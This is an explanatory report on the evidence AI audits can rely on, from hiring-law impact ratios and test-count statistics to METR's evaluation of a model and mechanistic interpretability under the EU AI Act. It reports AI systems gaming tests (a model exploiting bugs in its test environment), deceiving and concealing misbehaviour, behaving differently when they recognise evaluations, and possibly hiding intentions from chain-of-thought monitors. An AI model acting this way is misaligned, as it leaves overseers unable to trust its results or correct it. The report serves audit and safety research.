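Explanations matter more for some software that advises doctors. A 2016 law exempts certain programs from the FDA's device rules if doctors can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software, and if the programs meet other conditions. Programs that analyse medical images, such as IDx-DR, cannot use this exemption.

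### Hiring and the impact ratio

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The audit's central measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, the selection rates are 50% and 30%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. If the tool produces scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The city requires these figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not by age or disability.

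Two auditors with the same records should get the same ratio, and most readers can understand it. But the ratio is unstable for small groups. If the tool had selected 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio would again be 0.6, and selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.8. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool finds good employees. A tool that picked candidates at random would have ratios close to 1 over time and pass any threshold.

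Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio. US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but an employer with a ratio of 0.6 can comply with the city's law by publishing it. Laws against discrimination still apply, and the published figure might help a rejected candidate bring a case.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

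The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). This is partly a flaw in the law's design, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers are the first to judge whether theirs do. If an employer decides that its recruiters make the real decisions, it posts nothing, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from an employer with no tool. Better statistics would not solve this, because inspectors first need to know which companies have a tool to audit.

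The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. The law remains in force, and the New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) has since ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees.

### Whether anyone has required an account of internal mechanisms

The same few kinds of evidence recur in these fields, though not every field demands all of them.

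| | Credit | Medicine | Hiring in New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome statistics | Predicted against actual defaults | Clinical trials and accuracy studies | Impact ratios |
| Validation report | Model validation by the bank | Credibility assessment; tests for planned changes | Independent bias audit |
| Reasons for a single decision | Adverse action notice; GDPR explanation | Needed for some software to stay outside the device rules | Not required |

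None of these regulators has required an account of a model's internal computations. The CFPB came closest in 2022, when it told lenders to validate their explanations of complex models, but a lender could have tried to validate them by changing inputs and watching the outputs. Bank supervisors now mention interpretability measures only as an option.

Most of the duties that regulators enforce in credit, medicine and hiring concern effects on people, such as a refused loan, a missed diagnosis or a lower chance of an interview. An inspector can count these effects without examining the model's internals. A mechanistic finding would have to help the inspector estimate them where counts are unavailable or unreliable, for example among applicants a bank has never lent to.

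## How much can test results and operating records prove?

Most of the evidence companies file today consists of counts, such as wrong predictions among past borrowers or harmful requests that got past a filter, and logs of what a system did in use. How far an inspector can trust a count depends first on how many cases it covers.

### What a clean result supports

Suppose the developer of the hacking model sends its filter 300 disguised requests for attack code, and the filter blocks them all. The filter may still be faulty. If it lets through 1 such request in 100 on average, it has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of blocking all 300, assuming the requests are independent.

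Statisticians turn this reasoning into an upper bound on the failure rate, p. They look for the rate at which n clean trials would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three.

| Independent trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
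|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The true rate could be far lower than the bound, or even zero, but the test can't show that. Whether the bound is low enough depends on the use. A 1% failure rate might be tolerable in a tool that sorts customer emails, but an attacker with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. For the disasters that worry lawmakers, one success may be too many, and the number of trials needed soon becomes impractical. Supporting a rate of 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million trials without a failure.

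A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 47,000 trials to support a claimed rate of no more than 1 in 10,000. If red-teamers get 3 of 1,000 prompts past a filter for illegal images, the measured failure rate is 0.3%, but the upper bound is nearly 0.8%. A provider that reports only the measured rate doesn't disclose that the true rate could be more than twice as high.

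The bound also depends on how the testers worked. If they sent 30 requests ten times each, and the filter always treats identical requests the same way, they have 30 independent trials rather than 300, and the bound is about 10%. If the people or software scoring the test miss half of the successful attacks, the bound doubles. If the developer fixes the filter after each failure and reruns the same 300 requests until none gets through, the final result mostly shows that the filter now blocks those 300.

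### Real inputs that differ from the test

The rule of three also assumes that testers drew their inputs at random from those the system will receive in use. Suppose the developer tests the filter on 1,000 requests in English and the filter blocks them all, which gives a bound of 0.3%. After release, a tenth of the disguised requests arrive in other languages, and the filter misses a fifth of those. The real failure rate is at least 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, nearly seven times the bound. If the filter also blocked all of 30,000 English test requests, the bound would fall to 0.01%, but the real rate would not change.

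Attackers make this problem worse because they look for whatever the testers left out. The bank in the running example has a milder form of it, because it tests its credit model on last year's borrowers and next year's may face higher interest rates.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) states that, without additional assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system. The most important assumption is usually that test inputs resemble real ones. An auditor can look for evidence of this, for example by drawing test cases at random from recent requests instead of accepting the developer's list, and repeating the draw as use changes. Such sampling is impossible before launch, when there are no real requests.

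### Faults in the tests themselves

A test can also give the wrong answer about the cases it covers. The best-documented example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model writes a fix for each problem, and the fix counts as correct if it passes automated checks that the model cannot see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three engineers on each. AI developers then widely reported their scores on it when announcing new models.

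OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the problems, was a check that accepted only one way of writing the fix. One such check required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the checks covered features that nobody had asked for.

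Because OpenAI picked problems that models often failed, the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to all 500. But about 82 problems were faulty, which is at least 16% of the whole set. Leading scores had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, which suggests that some of the remaining failures came from the tests rather than the models.

OpenAI also found a problem that could make scores too high. Every leading model it checked could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks, so each had evidently seen some of the material in training. This may explain how GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Strict checks could therefore lower a model's score while leaked answers raised it, and nobody could tell from the score which effect was larger.

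OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the replacement's 731 public tasks were broken too. Some checks passed incomplete fixes. Human engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, while a review by AI agents under human supervision found 200, so the estimated error rate depended on who reviewed the tasks.

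In a test of a dangerous ability, a check that wrongly rejects a working answer makes the model look safer than it is. The hacking model completed 31 tasks against a cut-off of 50. If faulty checks rejected working answers on another 20 tasks, its true score would be 51, above the cut-off. An auditor might find this error by reading a sample of the failed attempts, but not by only recounting the passes and failures.

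### One set of runs, three results

Even with sound checks, someone has to decide what counts as success. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

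The model often cheated, in METR's sense of exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task ruled out. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The result depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
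| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same runs of the same model. There is an argument for each way of scoring the attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures makes sense because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task. But it might still be able to do the task, and finding a loophole can take skill. Discarding the attempts avoids having to decide whether they count as successes or failures, but it removes the data on several of the long tasks from which METR learns most.

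Suppose a law placed extra duties on models with a time horizon above 50 hours. Under METR's usual scoring rule, the model would fall below the threshold, as would its whole confidence interval, which ends at 40 hours. But the interval takes the scoring rule as given, so it doesn't rule out a misclassification. Fixing the metric in advance, as Article 9 of the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, would help only if the provider had anticipated that the model might cheat and specified how to score it.

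METR published all three results and called none of them robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A good auditor would do much the same when one source of evidence fails, but some of METR's substitute evidence came from the company whose model it was testing.

The terms of the work also limit its value as an audit. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR reported that this review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

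### Models that recognise tests

A language model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently when tested, much as drivers slow down when they see a speed camera. Its test results would then provide little evidence of how it behaves in real use. Researchers call this ability to recognize tests evaluation awareness.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Given a random transcript of each kind, the best model rates the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 89% of the time, and the weakest about 76%. Guessing would give 50%. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest did best. Because the researchers asked outright, they treat these figures as an upper bound on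 what a model would notice unprompted. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has verified.

Whether a model notices it is being tested matters to an auditor only if noticing changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. In September 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions, which they hide from the people they work for. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), some of the improvement after training against such behaviour may therefore reflect awareness of the test.

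Later experiments have produced mixed results. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers. When the researchers added a note to every prompt saying the prompt was part of an evaluation, the bias fell sharply in almost all the models they tried. Heidari and colleagues describe work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who compared open-weight models' answers with and without remarks about testing in the models' reasoning and found little difference.

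The two experiments changed different things. A model may take a note from the user as an instruction to be careful, while a remark inserted into its reasoning may add nothing it had not already picked up from the prompt. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, also separates the ability to detect a test from the tendency to act on it. A model could score highly on detection and still behave the same in tests and in ordinary use.

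Results from ordinary tests are even harder to interpret. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the difference, a test that always made the model suspicious would report a rate of 24%, even though the rate without suspicion was 39%. But the difference could have another cause, because the most obviously dangerous tasks might both look like tests and be easier to refuse. The study also found no systematic effect of test awareness on outcomes.

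The uncertainty alone can stop an audit. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developer intends) because the model so often mentioned being tested. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor in that position might issue a disclaimer. More trials would not have helped, because the model might have recognised those too.

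### The case for more than black-box access

Casper and colleagues made the best-known argument that auditors need to look inside the model. As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had mostly worked with black-box access. Casper and colleagues argued that such auditors cannot test every possible input. Nor can they examine a model separately from the filters around it, so they cannot tell whether the model or a filter stopped a harmful answer. They also warned that a developer who knows the test questions can fix those answers without fixing the underlying fault, and that methods that explain a decision only by changing the inputs can mislead.

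With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, instead of searching by trial and error. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it briefly on new examples) to see whether a dangerous ability that the developer tried to remove comes back. The paper recommended giving auditors documents, training data and the developer's own test results as well, partly so that they could aim their tests at whatever the developer had missed.

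In October 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* described black-box access as "minimally necessary" and defended its merits. Black-box tests work on any kind of model and carry less risk of leaking secrets. They also show what the system itself does, whereas an explanation of its internals may be wrong, though a model that recognises tests may behave differently in use.

The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. An auditor who gets one forbidden request past the filter has proved that the filter can fail, and doesn't need the model's weights to confirm it. Black-box access is weakest for claims that something never happens, or that a model lacks an ability its developer tried to remove.

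Mechanistic interpretability isn't necessarily the remedy. Several of the white-box techniques that Casper and colleagues recommended, such as targeted attacks and fine-tuning, produce visible failures that a second auditor can reproduce. Findings about circuits are harder to confirm and can change with the analyst's choices.

Access has improved since 2024, but unevenly. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the model's unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR's list of what it received did not include weights or activations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) found that outside evaluators often still get limited access, little information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate"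 access but doesn't define it, so the paper defines three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels and consider the top two not yet feasible.

### What logs can show

A log records what a system did with real inputs, so it avoids the mismatch between test and use. Suppose the bank handles 30,000 loan applications a month and logs every step. Software could check whether every refusal came with reasons, so the auditor would not need to estimate anything. If a person has to read each file, the auditor might draw 300 applications at random. Finding no faults in that sample would support a fault rate below 1%, which still allows up to 300 faulty files that month.

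Some faults leave no trace in a log, such as the refusal of an applicant who would have repaid. The company also keeps its own log, so the auditor has to establish that nobody has left out or altered entries. Proposals for tamper-evident records are meant to solve this problem. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists audit-trail gaps that prevent a later investigation as one of the ways AI agents can fail.

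Such gaps matter most after an incident. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, investigators would have to establish which agents acted, in what order, with whose permission and on which systems. They could learn most of this from complete logs, but much less about why the agents acted as they did. The reason affects whether the developer should change the model, the task or the security around it.

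### Reasoning traces as evidence

Investigators often read a model's written chain of thought to find out why it acted as it did. The chain of thought is better evidence of a problem than of the absence of one. An auditor has a strong lead if it contains a plan to cheat and the model then cheats, but learns much less from finding nothing suspicious.

METR found reasons for both trust and caution in the records of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents found by its internal monitoring, including deception and attempts to conceal misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured because the misbehaviour was fairly open and OpenAI had caught it. METR partly credited OpenAI's policy of not training the model against its chain of thought, since such training can teach a model to hide its intentions.

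METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer of these problems, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean record could then mean either that the model behaves better or that it hides more. METR thinks traditional testing before release cannot show which is true, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Many auditors never see a model's full reasoning, and summaries can leave out the remarks they are looking for. *Propensity Inference* (2026) limited its analysis of test awareness to models whose reasoning the researchers could consistently read, because they often had only summaries or no access at all.

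A model's full reasoning may also omit signs that it has recognised a test. Heidari and colleagues studied six open-weight models with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. In every model, the best version of the probe distinguished test prompts from real conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that the model had recognised a test, and the probe's score barely predicted which outputs did. This doesn't prove that the models recognised the tests, because the test prompts were maths problems and questions about honesty, which differ from everyday chat in many ways that a probe could detect. But it gives auditors a reason not to assume that a model hasn't recognised a test just because its output shows no sign of it.

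Scores for a model's reasoning can also change with the scoring instructions. Most researchers have another language model score the reasoning, because there is too much for people to read. Heidari and colleagues first used a cautious scale from 0 to 3 and found some sign of test awareness in roughly 3% to 6% of outputs from the trained versions of Olmo, an open model family. When they asked for a score from 0 to 100 instead, the share above zero rose to between 57% and 67%. Scoring was far more consistent for *SayDo*, where a second classifier from a different model family gave similar rates. An auditor who files such a figure would need to include the scoring instructions and, ideally, the scorer's results on examples where people already know the answer.

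## How do mechanistic methods work, and which legal requirements could their findings fill?

A model's written reasoning is an output, so an auditor who reads it still has to guess how well it matches the computation behind the answer. Mechanistic methods measure or alter that computation. They need white-box access, and researchers have developed them mainly on language models. So suppose the bank in the running example also uses a language model that reads loan applications and answers "approve" or "refuse", and an auditor has the weights of version 2.1.

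### Probing

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word. Probing tests whether someone can use those numbers to recover a particular fact, such as whether an applicant belongs to an ethnic minority.

1. The auditor runs 4,000 past applications through the model and records the activations at one layer.
2. She labels each application with the correct answer, minority or not.
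3. She trains a simple classifier, the probe, on 3,000 of the applications.
4. She counts how often the probe is right about the other 1,000.

The usual probe calculates a probability p from the activations h:

p = σ(w·h + b)

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight from the list w, adds the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training finds the weights that give the best predictions.

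Suppose the probe classifies 880 of the 1,000 applications correctly, and always guessing "not a minority" would be correct for 700. The auditor could write: "At layer 10 of version 2.1, a linear probe identified minority applicants with 88% accuracy on 1,000 new applications, compared with 70% for always guessing 'not a minority'."

This doesn't show that the model uses the information. The application contains a postcode, so the activations will probably carry some trace of ethnicity even if the answer never depends on ethnicity. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls this confusion of correlation with causation the typical pitfall of probing, and recommends a follow-up experiment that changes the activations. A poor result doesn't prove that the information is absent either, because a probe at another layer, or a more complex one, might have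 succeeded.

The auditor also needs each applicant's ethnicity to label the applications. The AI Act limits the sharing of such data, so an EU bank may have to train the probe itself while the auditor watches.

### Activation patching and circuit discovery

Activation patching tests for cause and effect. The auditor prepares two versions of an application that are identical except that the "clean" version mentions three missed payments and the "corrupted" version mentions none. She measures how strongly the model favours "refuse" over "approve", on a scale where the clean version scores 1.0. The corrupted version scores 0.2.

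She then runs the corrupted version again, but overwrites the activations of one component with the values they had in the clean run. The score rises to 0.8. Lan and colleagues define the effect of component k as the difference that this restoration makes:

Δ(k) = F(corrupted prompt with k restored) − F(corrupted prompt) = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

F is the score. The missed payments changed the score by 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, so restoring component k recovered 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 75% of that change. The auditor could write, "On this pair of applications, restoring component k recovered 75% of the effect of the missed payments." In practice she would average over many pairs.

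The percentages for different components can add up to more than 100%, so the 75% figure is not component k's share of responsibility for the refusal. A second component, restored alone, might raise the score from 0.2 to 0.7, which is 62.5% of the gap. This can happen when both components carry the same information. The auditor should therefore also run the clean version and overwrite component k with its corrupted values. If the score barely falls, component k is enough to produce the effect but not necessary for it, because other components can produce it too.

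The result also depends on the auditor's choices. Lan and colleagues warn that a corrupted prompt can push the model into states it would not normally reach, creating spurious effects. They add that scoring with probabilities instead of logits, the raw numbers the model converts into probabilities, can change which components seem most important.

Circuit discovery extends patching to the whole model to find the components that together produce a behaviour. In the standard example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one such sentence, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends at "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention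 heads, which are components that carry information from one word to another, and sorted those 26 into seven classes.

Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria:

- faithfulness: how well the circuit performs the task on its own, compared with the whole model
- completeness: whether the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task
- minimality: whether it leaves out everything the model does not need

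Many researchers now look for connections between components as well as the components themselves. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counted 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. Patching each one separately would take that many runs for every pair of prompts, so analysts usually estimate all the effects at once from how sensitive the score is to small changes. They then keep the strongest connections and check how well the resulting circuit works alone.

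For the bank's model, the auditor might write: "On 500 pairs of applications that differed only in missed payments, a circuit of 40 components reproduced 90% of the effect on the score." This finding would not show that the model treats missed payments the same way in other kinds of application, nor would it rule out another circuit that does as well.

### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

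Patching can locate an effect in a component without revealing what that component represents. Examining single neurons rarely reveals this either, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) note in *Interpretability as Alignment* that this problem gets worse in larger models.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that analysts train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of simpler patterns, called features:

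h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern, and each f is the strength of that pattern on the current input. The autoencoder might have 30,000 features. Training penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many features at once, so perhaps only 50 have a strength above zero for any one word. An analyst, or another language model, then reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and gives the feature a label such as "missed payments".

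An attribution graph shows how a model's active features affected one another and the answer on a single input. The analyst calculates how much each feature contributed to each later one and deletes the weak links. For one loan application, the graph might link the words "missed two payments" to a feature labelled "unreliable borrower", and that feature to the answer "refuse". The auditor could write, "For application 1207, the features labelled 'missed payments' and 'short employment' supplied 60% of the traced influence on the refusal."

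The graph can trace only part of the model's computation, because an autoencoder never reconstructs the activations perfectly. The feature labels are also interpretations. Lan and colleagues describe "feature absorption", in which a feature appears to represent a concept but fails to activate in some cases where the concept is present. For example, the "missed payments" feature might stay at zero for people who missed mortgage payments because a more specific feature has taken over those cases. An auditor who relied on the label would then undercount the people who missed payments.

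Sengupta and colleagues add that the features can differ between training runs of the autoencoder. They also cite a benchmark on which other attribution methods often located circuits better than autoencoder features did. As with probing, the auditor would need to use patching to confirm that a feature affects the answer.

### Steering

In steering, the auditor adds a pattern to the activations and observes how the model's behaviour changes. One common way to find a pattern is to average the activations over applications that mention missed payments, do the same for applications that don't, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a list of numbers v, called a direction. The auditor then adds it to the activations on new applications:

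h′ = h + cv

The number c sets the strength. If the model normally refuses 150 of 500 applications and refuses 240 when c = 4, the auditor could write: "Adding the 'missed payments' direction at layer 10, at strength 4, raised refusals from 30% to 48%."

This shows that the direction can change decisions, but not that it normally does. A large enough value of c creates activations that no real application would produce. Lan and colleagues also caution that steering can be less effective on inputs unlike those the analyst used to find the direction.

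*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) calls for researchers to check whether an intervention leaves unrelated behaviour intact. If adding the direction also makes the model misread incomes, the direction represents something broader than missed payments. The paper also cites evidence that prompting and fine-tuning often control language models better than steering does. That is a serious drawback for a developer who wants to change a model's behaviour, but less so for an auditor, who only wants to know what affects it.

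### Where the findings match the law

Mahale calls mechanistic interpretability the "obvious source" of evidence for a file under Annex IV of the AI Act. Whether that is right depends on which part of the file the evidence is for.

A circuit is a poor fit for the description of the system's general logic. The bank can meet this requirement by describing its design choices. A circuit would add what the model learned from its training data, but only for one behaviour. If the auditor has traced how the model handles missed payments, the bank still has no mechanistic findings to file about income, existing debts or joint applications. The bank could include the circuit as an example, but presenting it as the general logic would mislead the reader.

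To meet the duty to help people interpret the system's output, the bank has to show that its loan officers can use what the system shows them. Orgad and colleagues cite earlier research finding that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance. A diagram of features on the officers' screen might therefore represent the model faithfully without helping them catch a wrongly refused loan.

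Mechanistic work could help loan officers indirectly. Orgad and colleagues cite researchers who used a model's internal mechanisms to detect, while it was running, inputs on which it was likely to fail because they differed from its training data. The bank could use such a signal to warn officers about unusual applications, and they would not need to understand the mechanism.

Among mechanistic methods, an attribution graph comes closest to giving an applicant the reasons for a decision, because it also concerns a single case. But the bank can usually answer her more easily by rerunning the model without her missed payments, which needs only black-box access.

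The graph would be more useful for checking that answer. For example, it might suggest that the model had inferred her ethnicity from her postcode. The auditor would still have to confirm this by patching, but would know where to patch.

Risk identification is the best match of the five. Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks, and a finding can help with that even if it turns out to be a false alarm. Suppose the probe shows that the bank's model encodes minority status, and patching suggests that this affects some refusals. The bank could then give the model 1,000 pairs of applications identical except for the postcode, count how often the answer changes, and put that count in the file. The mechanistic finding would explain why the bank ran the test.

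Medical researchers are looking for similar risks. Orgad and colleagues cite work suggesting that activation patching may reveal when a language model relies too heavily on a patient's demographic details in a clinical prediction.

Article 15 requires robustness, so the auditor mainly needs to know how often the system fails when inputs contain errors or someone attacks it. Identifying a mechanism can reveal a weak point, but it doesn't measure how often the system fails. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, found that in five language models the refusal of harmful requests depended heavily on a single direction in the activations. This suggests that anyone who can modify the model could disable the refusals fairly easily. The developer would still need a conventional test to find out how often an attacker who can only send prompts would succeed.

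### A model, a system and its readers

The AI Act regulates a system in use, but all four methods analyse only a model. The bank's system also includes the software that extracts text from the application form, the cut-off, any fixed rules on affordability, and the loan officers. If the software misreads "0 missed payments" as "8 missed payments", the attribution graph will correctly trace the refusal to missed payments but will not show that the number was misread.

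AI agents have even more parts outside the model. Syed and colleagues list memory, the software that runs tools, and an orchestrator that assigns tasks to several agents. They note that failures often cross the boundaries between these parts. Suppose an agent refuses a loan because its memory still contains another applicant's debts. An analysis of the model might show that it used the debts normally, so the auditor would learn more from the log of what the memory returned.

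A technical file must also cover the system's whole intended purpose, while most mechanistic findings concern a narrow task. Wang and colleagues explained how a model completes one pattern of sentence. A study by He and colleagues examined models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, but on only three tasks: completing such sentences, naming a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. Orgad and colleagues observe that many studies of language models look only at the next token, which is the next word or piece of a word the model produces. The bank's model could be studied this way because it answers with one word. A model that writes a three-page credit assessment produces thousands of tokens, and a mistake on page one can affect everything that follows.

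Different readers also need different explanations. According to Orgad and colleagues, policymakers and auditors need summaries of the whole system, experts need explanations tied to their own field, and ordinary users need a rationale in human terms. They contrast these with what circuit discovery currently provides, such as "layers 7 and 9 interact together".

Mahale has tried to bridge this gap with a program that converts circuits into statements a provider could file. The version for people who oversee a system starts with whether early, middle or late layers dominate, then gives the size of the circuit and the most influential part of the input. The version for people affected by a decision starts with the most influential part of the input. A rejected loan applicant might use that if the input is her own application. But a loan officer who learns that a "distributed" circuit in the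 "early layers" produced a refusal still doesn't know whether to overrule it.

Someone also has to check that a finding is still true after it has been simplified for its readers. Mahale programmed the translation in advance, which at least means that the same circuit always produces the same statement, so an auditor can inspect the rules.

### Proving that a mechanism is absent

Auditors often want to report that a model does not contain something, such as a hidden rule for refusing minority applicants. Orgad and colleagues call verifying such claims a central challenge for regulation. They describe it as "currently largely unsolved, even for public or open-weight models", which means that having all the weights is not enough to verify them.

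Part of the difficulty is statistical. He and colleagues derived a lower limit on the number of trials, n, that an experiment needs on average to establish a claim about a mechanism. For a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the claim, the limit is

n ≥ ln(1/0.05) ÷ D ≈ 3 ÷ D

D is how much information each trial gives for distinguishing the actual mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. If the claim is that a filter's failure rate is below p, and the filter never fails, D is roughly p and the formula gives 3/p clean trials, which is the rule of three. If D is zero, no number of trials is enough.

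He and colleagues built an example in which behavioural tests give a D of exactly zero. One small network has units that feed back into each other and the other is a one-way chain, but at the time step studied their outputs follow the same probabilities for every input, so input–output tests at that step could never distinguish them. Recording one internal unit was expected to give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. Recording all four units was expected to reach the same odds after about four trials.

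This is a strong argument for looking inside a network, but the same paper also shows that networks with very different internal organisation can produce identical recordings when just one unit is left unrecorded. An auditor who receives activations from only some components may likewise be unable to tell such networks apart, however much data the developer supplies.

An analyst needs only one example to show that some small group of attention heads is enough to produce an answer, but must rule out every smaller group to show that none of them is enough. He and colleagues tested both kinds of claim on seven language models. They counted a group as sufficient if copying its outputs from a different prompt made the model switch to that prompt's answer in more than a set share of cases, such as 90%.

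| Claim | What the analyst must check | Patched runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Some group of at most k heads is enough | One successful group | 32 to 45,000 |
| No single head is enough | Every head in the model | About 1,000 |
| No pair of heads is enough | 56,280 to 165,600 pairs, depending on the model | 100,000 to 300,000 |

They established 220 of 223 claims of the first kind and all 118 they tried of the other two kinds. But the number of runs needed rises steeply with group size. A model with 576 heads has 165,600 pairs of heads and about 31.7 million groups of three. At the same rate of just under two runs per group, ruling out every group of three would take roughly 57 million runs.

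Researchers commonly measure a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and compare it with a threshold, but this shortcut can lead them to accept false claims. In GPT-2 models, He and colleagues found that when a circuit's true success rate missed the threshold by half a percentage point, the shortcut still passed it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their procedure, which keeps testing until the evidence is strong enough, accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 attempts.

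Even the claims in the last row are far narrower than "this model contains no hidden rule against minorities". They cover one kind of component, one task and one precise definition of success. A hidden rule might use other components, or spread across hundreds of them. It might also depend on a rare trigger, such as a particular phrase in the application. If none of the auditor's prompts contain that phrase, the rule never activates, and patching those prompts will not reveal it.

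An auditor can still make limited statements, for example that no single head changed the answer on more than 1% of 2,000 tested applications. This may be enough for high-risk systems, because the AI Act requires providers to reduce risks to an acceptable level, not to prove that every dangerous mechanism is absent. The problem is more serious when developers of the most capable models claim that a model has no hidden goals or no longer has a dangerous ability.

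### Evidence for audits, or an unsolved problem?

Sengupta and colleagues at the company Lexsi Labs want mechanistic findings to be "the evidentiary layer for audits, certification, and insurance". They argue that training a model to give better outputs can leave unsafe or deceptive processes intact. An auditor who tests only outputs might then approve a model whose good outputs come from those processes.

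They propose building models so that outsiders can inspect them. Developers would make the model modular, limit how many meanings each unit can have, and keep a tamper-proof log of which circuits contributed to each decision. A certification body could rerun the same interventions on every new version and check that the circuits behave as before. Insurers could examine how easily the safety-critical circuits fail. In the bank's case, a regulator might trace the lending decision through the model to check that it complies with anti-discrimination law.

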